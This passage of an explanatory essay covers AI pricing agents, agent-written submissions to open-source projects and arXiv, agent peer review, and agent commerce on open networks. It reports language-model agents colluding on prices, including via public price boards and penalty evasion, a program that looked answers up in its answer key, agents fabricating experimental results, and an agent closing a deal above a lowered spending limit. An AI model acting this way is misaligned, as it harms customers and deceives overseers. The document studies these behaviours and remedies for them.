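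High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one round. The other algorithm cut its price in the next round (from 1.78 to about 1.54, for example), and the two gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the algorithm that undercut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

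Two controls support this reading. Algorithms with no memory, which can't punish anyone, priced almost competitively, and so did algorithms that gave little weight to future profits. At δ = 0.35 the profit gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding prices to the nearest of the 15 options. In this market, permanent punishment would sustain monopoly prices only above a δ of about 0.4. The corresponding threshold in the worked example was 0.5.

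Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The gain fell to 64% with three algorithms and 56% with four. Early experiments with people often found tacit collusion among two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments found more of it in larger groups.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence is scarce because real sellers rarely disclose what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) works around this problem by studying the German petrol market, where stations must disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017.

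There was no public list of stations that had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly from the summer of 2017.

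Comparing adopters with other stations would still mislead if, for example, well-managed stations both bought the software and earned more. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for its headquarters' decision to promote or subsidise it. Such a decision makes a given station more likely to adopt for reasons that have little to do with that station.

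Estimated this way, adoption raised a station's margin (its price minus its cost) by roughly 15%. Margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened.

In markets with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov estimate the rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station did, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become nearly 14. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to match an increase.

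The estimates depend on guesses about which stations adopted the software, and on the assumption that brands promoting it did nothing else that raised their margins at the same time. The estimates have also changed between versions. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues gave 28% for markets with two stations that both adopted, though the 40% estimate covers a broader group.

The data can't show whether competing stations bought the same software or different products that learned to react to each other, and the two cases would need different remedies. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. The most complete account of how algorithms collude comes from a simulation, because the best field study found the expected effect but did not observe the algorithms themselves.

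### Agents that already know about price wars

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, which starts with no knowledge of prices, a language model has been trained on text about cartels. Anthropic's multi-agent experiments suggest how quickly this can matter. Between three and eight agents sold the same goods at identical wholesale costs, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

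Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's offers. Disclosed pump prices may have had the same effect in Germany.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but its evidence for the second is thinner. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition, so the case for collusion depends on how far the matched price was above the wholesale cost. Anthropic doesn't report price levels or the number of runs for this game. Sellers can also collude without charging the same steady price. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms colluded in nearly all sessions, though only about 28% of sessions ended with both charging the same steady price. A test like the forced price cut would show whether Anthropic's agents were punishing one another or just copying.

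Agents also used a messaging channel to fix prices in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a report on a simulated auction where both buyers and sellers could send private messages. The agents were instructed to maximise profit, and the prompt did not mention collusion. According to the report, the simulation is a game with an unrealistic rule for setting the final price.

Agents' messages are an imperfect guide to their actions. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task, gave some of them a secret channel. Most models showed a tendency to collude, but agents often planned collusion in their messages and then chose actions that did not carry it out, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm in such cases. Reading messages would not help an auditor of Anthropic's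 second game, because there were none.

Similarity between agents does not always help them collude either. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

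### Long training, simple markets and new sellers

A first objection to Calvano and colleagues' result is how long training took. At a moderate rate of experimentation, prices took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years at one round every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before they settle, and that a firm can train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained algorithms with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. Some of the training carried over, since the gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. If the original training takes several years, though, recovery could still take months, with lower profits in the meantime.

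This objection is now much weaker for language-model agents. Anthropic's agents took three rounds to agree on minimum prices, and their training was unrelated to that market.

The objection that the simulated market is too simple is harder to dismiss. Calvano and colleagues tested more complicated versions, and the profit gain was 70% to 80% with random swings in demand, 70% with a choice of 100 prices, and 71% with a large cost advantage for one seller. But they tested these changes separately, and a real market has all of them at once. They also note that a seller whose rival cuts its price may not know whether the rival is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier. The German study answers part of this objection because it observed a real market, but petrol is a nearly uniform product with public prices and few nearby sellers, which are about the best conditions for collusion.

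High prices should also attract new sellers. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain dropped below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable. Of the changes they tried, this one weakened collusion the most. The test still understates the threat from entry, because a real outsider would enter because prices were high, not at random.

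How much new sellers protect customers from high prices depends on the market. Building a petrol station takes land and permits, while opening another online shop run by an agent may take an afternoon. But if the newcomer's agent reads the same public listings, it may charge the same high price. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness was hard to assess. That still seems about right for sellers who set their prices independently.

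### What competition law reaches

Competition law is the closest thing these sellers have to a common authority, but it mostly prohibits agreements rather than high prices. Rival firms that agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software. (The same rule limits what competing AI developers may agree among themselves.) Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that firms do not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions if each adopts pricing software on its own and prices then rise.

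Authorities look for communication because a court can't easily tell a collusive price from one raised by high costs or demand, and it can't inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. Anthropic's first game would leave them a record of agents agreeing on minimum prices, while the second would leave only a list of public prices.

Several economists have suggested examining the pricing rule itself, because software can be inspected. An authority could order a firm to hand over its algorithm, then run it in a simulation of the industry to see whether it punishes price cuts. Calvano and colleagues tested their own algorithms this way. The test would be harder with an agent built on a language model, since its behaviour depends on its instructions, its memory and its rivals' recent actions, and the provider may later replace the model. An authority could still test how the agent behaves, but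 it would not find the pricing rule written in the code.

The law offers more grounds for action when competitors use the same supplier. Clark and Ershov describe a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which one software firm (the hub) collects data from competing customers (the spokes) and sends each of them a recommended price. The competitors don't need to contact one another.

RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, became the main test of this idea. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords fed the software private information about their rents and leases. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. The settlement would bar RealPage from using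 competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also have to change features that held rents up and accept a court-appointed monitor.

A similar case against Las Vegas hotels failed. Guests sued in January 2023 over the hotels' use of software called Rainmaker. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The guests had not shown that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. Together, the two cases make pooling private data a much bigger legal risk than sharing a supplier.

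Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. New York's, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that gathers information from several owners and uses it to recommend prices or lease terms. That law applies only to housing, while California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's price, and lets plaintiffs bring a case without first ruling out that the firms acted independently.

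California's law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and New York's requires a shared tool that gathers owners' data. Neither clearly covers two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices and learn not to undercut. If both agents run on the same general-purpose model, someone could argue that the model is a common pricing algorithm, but that would stretch a law written with firms like RealPage in mind.

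Limits on shared data stop a hub from telling each landlord what the others privately charge, but they don't keep sellers from seeing public prices, such as pump prices in Germany and the listings in Anthropic's game. Customers need public prices to find the cheapest seller. A rule that hid them would make undercutting harder for rivals to detect, but also less rewarding, since fewer customers would notice the lower price.

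### A written ban and an enforced one

A marketplace can make rules for its own sellers without waiting for a legislature. The easiest approach is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this instruction with a ban that carried penalties.

In one experiment, two firms, each run by a language-model agent, sold the same two products and decided how much of each to produce. The more they produced, the lower the price. Firms in this situation can collude by dividing the market, with each producing only one of the products. The experiment followed one from 2024 by Lin and colleagues, whose agents divided the market without any way to communicate.

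Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on it. In the third, a program tracked how much each firm produced and moved suspected firms up a published ladder of penalties, from a warning to a fine and then a temporary suspension. A firm could move back down if its market became competitive again.

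| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Grazier's coding agents had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale, breaking a written rule until the server enforced it.

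The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 games. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the worked example at the start, a seller earning 10 would keep 6.5 after a 35% fine and 2.5 after a 75% fine, both more than the 2 it would earn by competing. Even if the program caught collusion every time, only the 100% fine would make it less profitable than competing.

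Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the general condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. As with fines among the ten companies, the less often the program catches an offence, the larger the penalty has to be.

The result has some weaknesses. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the collusion score measures the same two things, so the agents may partly have learned to look competitive. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines account for some of that drop. The agents under enforcement also received a notice about their status every round, which may have influenced them separately from the fines. The market had only two sellers, and they could not send messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the fixed thresholds and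 the narrow market as weaknesses.

The enforcement program needs someone with the right to fine every seller. An online marketplace has that right over the shops on its own site, but it may have little reason to lower prices if it takes a percentage of each sale. Nobody has that right over agents that sell through separate websites.

### Measures borrowed from human cartels

Authorities have long experience in breaking up cartels. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the authorities' methods into five kinds and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents.

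| Measure | Example among people | Proposed counterpart for agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower an agent's reward, remove its tools or exclude it from the market | An owner can alter the agent slightly and relaunch it as new |
| Leniency | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting the cartel | Protect the first agent that breaks ranks | An agent may collude without representing what it does as collusion |
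| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Log prices and messages, and have separate agents check them | Similar models can act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids keep cartel members from seeing who cheats | Hide or delay information about rivals | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
| Governance | Outside monitors sit in on procurement meetings | Keep the people who train agents away from the controls that check them | There are too many interactions for people to review |

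Changing the market's design is the remedy that follows most directly from the arithmetic of the repeated game. Delaying news of a price cut by one round raised the threshold for collusion from 0.5 to 0.71, so sellers who value the next round at 0.6 of the present one would stop colluding. The European Commission used a related remedy when it made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises that did not bind them. Those announcements were of little use to customers but helped rivals predict prices. A marketplace could similarly show shoppers current prices but refuse to publish sellers' statements about future ones.

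Leniency schemes can reward sellers for undercutting as well as for confessing. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023), under which the first seller to undercut receives a top-up if its rivals retaliate. Suppose the top-up restored an undercutter's profit to 10 a round during a price war. Undercutting would then bring 18 once and 10 a round afterwards, which beats the 10 a round from keeping prices high at any value of δ. Each seller would want to undercut first, high prices would collapse, and in theory nobody would ever have to pay the top-up. But agents might take turns colluding and defecting to collect it.

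Some of the other proposals assume more control than anyone has in a market of competing sellers. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), which Idowu and colleagues also describe, a penalty for charging more than the market average brought collusion close to zero. But the researchers built the penalty into the algorithms' learning rule, and a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to install it.

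Evidence conflicts on whether mixing models helps prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues recommend using agents from different providers, citing a finding by Keppo and colleagues (2025) that variety among algorithms reduces collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no such benefit. With no rules in place, their three mixed pairs averaged a collusion score of 3.22, and their three matched pairs averaged 2.98. Their experiment had two firms dividing two products, which may be too easy a problem for differences between models to matter. Variety could still help in a market with more sellers, but a regulator relying on it now would be taking a risk.

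Fining the owner instead of the agent avoids the problem of relaunched agents, but the owner's wrongdoing can be hard to prove. An owner who told an agent to maximise profit, without mentioning competitors, may learn of the collusion only from the accounts. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms already caught in prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of making the suppliers of pricing software liable. Either change would give the people who choose and build pricing agents a reason to test how the agents respond to a price cut before deploying them.

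## Agent-written submissions and the people who review them

Agents that write code or research papers can take up strangers' time, because somebody has to check the work. Almost anyone can propose changes to an open-source software project or submit a paper to a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. A few people, many of them volunteers, decide what to accept. Their attention is a common-pool resource, since an hour spent on one submission is no longer available for another.

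### What a submission costs

If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a submission and accepts one in twenty, the reviewer spends 20 × 0.5 = 10 hours for each submission accepted, including nine and a half hours on submissions that are rejected. The sender may have spent a minute telling an agent what to do.

Suppose a project's reviewers have 20 hours a week, enough for 40 submissions. At first 40 arrive each week, 10 of them good, and the reviewers accept those 10. Then people start sending in their agents' work, and 400 arrive each week, 20 of them good. The reviewers still have time for only 40. If they pick at random, they find and accept two good ones on average, a fifth as many as before, even though twice as many good ones arrived.

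No single sender has a reason to stop submitting. If an accepted contribution is worth $100 to its sender, perhaps because it helps with a job application, a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance is worth $5, far more than the minute of effort it takes. If a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, half an hour spent reviewing that submission costs the project $30. A company that runs its own team of agents pays for both the writing and the approval, but here the sender doesn't pay for the reviewer's time or bear the delay to everyone else in the queue.

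Reviewers have new hours available each week. But a volunteer who spends every evening rejecting bad code may quit, leaving fewer hours for review in later weeks.

### Pull requests at Hugging Face

In March 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company's largest open-source repositories were receiving about one pull request every three minutes, according to ScatterAI's *Autonomous AI Agents Are Flooding Open-Source Repos With Junk PRs* (2026). He said this made GitHub, the site that hosts them, "literally unusable". If each pull request took 30 minutes to review, that rate would require 240 hours of review a day, or 30 people working eight hours each.

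Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) reports much lower figures for Transformers, one of those repositories. It covers 772 pull requests that agents appear to have written. The monthly number rose from about 44 in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026, which is fewer than six a day. Delangue's rate implies 480 a day, but it covers several repositories, and because it comes from a social media post, it may describe a brief peak.

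Many of the pull requests repeat one another. When someone reports a visible bug, ten or twenty pull requests with the same fix often appear within hours. In one case, 39 people responded to a call for a routine change, and each submitted a pull request applying it to a different file. At 30 minutes each, reviewing these would take 19.5 hours, although one pull request could have covered every file.

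Many of the senders are students and junior developers who believe they are helping and can't tell whether their agent's code is correct. Hugging Face decided against blocking new accounts or people with no accepted work because that would shut out genuine beginners. Instead, it put clearer warnings in its contribution rules, with penalties that increase for repeat offenders. It says this helped considerably but gives no figures.

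Hugging Face also tried to use what was valid in the requests. Even a wrong fix can point to a real bug, so the team treated each request as a donation of computing time. Its software grouped requests that mentioned the same issue or changed similar code. An agent then tried to merge each group into a separate copy of Transformers and checked whether the result still worked. Some groups merged cleanly, and the agent rejected others because the main version already had the change.

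After hundreds of merges, the copy scored exactly the same as the original on three benchmarks with three small models. This is weak evidence that the changes were safe, because every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 questions per test, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the tests may never have run the altered code. The experiment also shifted some of the burden onto the project, since checking every incoming request used up its AI subscriptions within hours and a person still had to review the output.

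### The growth in arXiv submissions

The preprint server arXiv, which serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, has a similar problem with papers. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) looked for the effect of agents on the number of submissions. He used only dates, subject categories and author lists, because detectors of AI-written text are unreliable.

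If submissions grow by a constant percentage, the logarithm of the monthly count follows a straight line. Contaldi's model lets the line bend:

ln N(t) = a + b × t + Σ cⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ) + calendar effects + error

N(t) is the number of submissions in a month, t is time in years, b sets the initial growth rate, and each cⱼ changes the rate from date τⱼ onwards. With b = 0.077, submissions grow by 8% a year, and a later c of 0.1 would raise that to 19%. The calendar effects allow for the season and the number of weekdays in the month. Contaldi tried every month as a possible break in the growth rate and kept a break only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for added complexity.

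Apart from the pandemic's disruption, he found two breaks. The first came in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and reflects the growth of AI research. Until late 2025, computer science papers increased by 24% a year, while papers in other fields increased by about 8%. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of several new models designed for long autonomous work. From December to September, papers outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics papers more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

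A few prolific authors can't explain most of that increase. The number of papers equals the number of authors times the papers per author, divided by the authors per paper. In mathematics, the number of authors grew by a factor of 1.64 and papers per author by 1.14, and smaller teams contributed another factor of 1.11, which multiply to about 2.08 overall. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the growth comes from having more authors.

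More people are also publishing alone. The table compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, leaving out papers listed under computer science.

| Field | Papers with one author | Papers with several authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | +71% | +13% |
| Quantitative biology | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | +28% | +6% |

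Contaldi uses experimental particle physics as a control because its submission growth shows no break in 2025 or 2026. Single-author papers there also grew faster than papers with several authors in 2026, but they had fallen by 11% the year before and grew more slowly over the two years combined. The control supports his argument, though it is noisier than the other fields.

The timing fits the arrival of capable agents but doesn't prove that they caused the increase. Submission counts can't show which papers agents helped to write, or whether the papers are any good. Mathematics grew the most, even though mathematicians had the lowest adoption of a popular coding agent in the one survey Contaldi cites. He suggests that the important factor is whether researchers can do all of their work at a desk. His best estimate is that single-author papers began to take a larger share of mathematics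 in September 2025, slightly before the model releases he links to the surge, though the shift could plausibly have begun as late as November. An unrelated change in the more theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern, but Contaldi knows of none.

Contaldi's own paper is an example of what he describes. Claude Opus 5.5, running as an agent, collected and analyzed the data and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interactions from him. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

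### Who pays for each remedy

Every remedy moves some of the reviewers' cost to someone else.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Productive authors with good work | One or two poor papers each from many people |
| Vouching by known contributors | Newcomers who know nobody, and those who vouch | Work that the voucher did not read |
| Deposit returned on acceptance | Senders of rejected work | Poor work from confident or wealthy senders |
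| Disclosure of AI use | Honest senders | Work by people who hide it |
| Suspension for unchecked AI output | Careless authors | Errors that leave no obvious trace |
| Peer review before posting | Journals and conferences | Whatever their reviewers miss |
| Automated triage | Whoever pays for the computing, and authors it wrongly rejects | Flaws that the software can't recognise |

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have held back at most that share. Contaldi found no visible drop in submissions in the first three weeks. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025. But rejected papers count towards the limit, so a poor submission now uses up one of the submitter's two places for the month.

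A deposit charges for poor work more directly. Suppose a sender pays $10 and gets it back if reviewers accept the submission. With a one-in-twenty chance of winning the earlier $100, the sender expects to gain $5 and lose $9.50, so submitting isn't worthwhile. A sender with an even chance expects to gain $50 and lose $5. The deposit can be much smaller than the $30 cost of a review and still discourage bad submissions, but only if senders know their chances. The students who send code to Hugging Face think it is good, so they would pay and lose their money. A project that keeps the lost deposits would also profit from rejecting work.

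In a vouching system, someone with more knowledge judges how likely a submission is to be good. If known contributors lose the right to vouch after backing bad work, they have a reason to read a submission before vouching for it. Reading it takes the contributor's time instead of the reviewer's, so vouching saves effort overall only if the contributor already knows the newcomer or the problem.

The essay *preprint servers of AI generated papers* describes a different approach at arXiv, which requires authors to disclose significant use of AI and take full responsibility for the result. Disclosure saves reviewers time only if they treat the disclosed papers differently, which gives authors a reason not to disclose. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, James Zou, who co-organised a conference for AI-written papers in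 October 2025, said that people already have incentives to hide or play down their use of AI.

arXiv also threatens authors with a year's suspension for posting unchecked AI output. It requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text, according to CERN Courier (2026) in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The high standard of proof protects innocent authors, but it also means that an author can avoid suspension by checking the references and nothing else.

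Some preprint servers have shifted reviewing work to other outlets. The Decoder reports that arXiv now accepts computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors to find other outlets. Because the pause applied to a topic, it also excluded careful papers about AI that people had written themselves.

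Automated triage could save the most time. At Zou's conference, AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48. The time saved depends on what share of the bad submissions the software removes and what share of the good ones it removes by mistake. In the earlier example of 400 submissions, if those shares are 90% and 10%, 38 bad and 18 good submissions remain. Reviewing them takes 28 hours, or about 1.6 hours for each accepted submission instead of 10.

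### Agents from 35 laboratories review one another

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the broadest test of agents as reviewers. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. People chose the research topics and budgets, while the agents designed and ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies with code and data. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

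In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that price, reviews would no longer be scarce if they were good enough, which the experiment tested in several ways.

| What the experiment checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafts with a known flaw, read by referees that saw only the text | Referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 |
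| Corrected versions of those drafts | Referees raised the same objection to 10 of 16 |
| Major criticisms, tested by running scripts on the study's data | 77 of 156 overturned the main conclusion |
| Minor criticisms, tested the same way | 24 of 120 overturned the main conclusion |

The corrected drafts stated their limitations, and the referees often treated the admission as if it were the original flaw. If a project rejected everything such referees objected to, and they objected to bad and good submissions at the same rates as to the flawed and corrected drafts, about 119 bad submissions and 7 or 8 good ones would get through out of 400. Reviewers would then spend about 8.4 hours on each submission they accepted, which is hardly better than 10 hours. Sixteen drafts is a small sample, but all 21 text-only judging set-ups tested in the experiment also failed a basic check involving text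 with scrambled words.

Running the code worked much better. When the usual referees ran out of credits, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew it.

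The scripts also showed that the referees' "major" and "minor" labels were unreliable. About half of the major criticisms did not overturn the main conclusion, while 24 of the minor ones, a fifth, did. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed those 24.

The agents were fairly honest about their mistakes. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. People who send code to Hugging Face gain only if someone accepts it, so they may not be as open.

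The comparison with human research is less convincing. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies against matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. But the models read only the text, like the referees that had performed badly. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

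In one research area, continual learning, 20% of agent studies introduced something new, such as a method or a problem setting, compared with 90% of human papers. Major conferences had accepted all the human papers, whereas the agent studies had passed no such selection, so the gap probably overstates the difference between agent and human research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes the preprint's conclusion that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour".

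The setting also made checking by computer easier, because most experiments used small language models and a reviewer could rerun them, unlike a year of fieldwork. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody fully verified this. Agents running on the same models also shared blind spots.

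### Releasing research that nobody has reviewed

Another response to the shortage of reviewers is to publish work without review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of coding agents a field to work in, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, so they released everything unedited, as it stood on 25 September.

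The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and the output may contain results that others can use. Releasing all of it lets people see what current agents produce, including the failures, and repeat the experiment in their own fields. Nobody has to read a labelled archive, so it takes up less of reviewers' time than the same drafts would if the researchers sent them to journals.

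Publication relies on authors checking their work before anyone else sees it. In their own paper, Gusev and Bernal Neira concede the main objection, that no number of later reviews can replace this first check. Without it, each reader has to verify the work. If a draft takes five hours to verify and 50 readers each do so separately, they spend 250 hours on something the author could have done in five. Readers who skip the check may build on a mistake.

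Agents' reports of their own work have often been wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents handled the engineering well, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

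Gusev and Bernal Neira respond to such evidence by arguing that a failure shows only what one model could not do on one date, and that later models have often overcome such limits within months. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to their agents, but it doesn't show that the unchecked part of their archive is sound.

The case for release is strongest for the formal proofs, because a reader can use a program called a proof assistant to check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and formalising and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report, and part of their task was to confirm that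 the computer had checked the right statement.

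## Agents of different owners on open networks

When two agents meet on the open internet, no one is in charge of the exchange, whereas the people who run a code project or a preprint server can reject submissions. The agents' owners may live in different countries and never learn each other's names, and no marketplace has set terms that bind them both.

### One purchase between strangers

Suppose a small company needs a dozen refurbished servers. Its purchasing agent finds a seller's agent through a public registry, though neither owner has heard of the other. The seller asks $18,000, $2,000 less than the company's usual supplier charges.

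| Step | Who can vouch | Who can refuse | Who keeps a record | Who makes good a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the seller | Nobody, if anyone can add a listing | The buyer's agent | The registry's operator, perhaps | Nobody |
| Checking who the seller is | An issuer of credentials that the buyer trusts | Either agent | The issuer | Usually nobody |
| Agreeing on terms | Each owner, for its own agent's authority | Either side, until it commits | Each side separately | The side at fault, if a court can reach it |
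| Paying | The banks and the card company | Either bank | The banks and the card company | A bank or the seller, under card rules |
| Delivering | The carrier, for the parcel but not its contents | The buyer | The carrier and each side | The seller, if the buyer can find it |

The registry is a weak starting point. Agents use similar directories to find tools such as price-comparison services, and other agents increasingly write those tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute which found that the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A comparison tool that favours one seller can stay in an open directory because nobody is responsible for removing it. A cryptographic signature from the publisher proves where the tool came from, but not that the publisher is honest.

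Even honest agents can agree to terms their owners don't want. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. The company could use the marketplace's dispute process, but a buyer on an open network would have to persuade the seller or sue. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented the overspending, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

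A late check also has to use the right record. X's POLIS experiment tested passing restricted files to another organisation's agent. Violations got through in 0 of 384 runs when the guard checked the original owner's permission, and in 22 when it checked the file's current label.

Payment has the most protection, because banks and card companies already bind both sides to their rules. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Holders of some Australian bank cards can authorise an agent to make a purchase, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each tell that an agent made it. In effect, the card company runs a small federated system inside an open network. This helps the seller trust the payment, but the buyer still knows little about the servers.

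If the servers arrive broken, each owner has its own log, which it could have edited. Reid and colleagues suggest that each owner sign the record of what its agent did. The signature stops the owner from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

### What an identity proves

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two technical standards that could help the buyer at the second step. A decentralised identifier is a unique name that an agent or its owner controls without a central registry. It leads to a file of public keys, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder, for instance that a seller has completed 500 sales. The buyer's agent can check the signature by itself,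 but it still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, because fraudsters can issue credentials too.

An identifier alone shows only that the same key holder is using it again. The simplest kind needs no registration, which suits an agent created for one task but also a seller that plans to take payment and disappear. To recover money from such a seller, the buyer must be able to trace the identifier to a person or company that a court can compel to pay.

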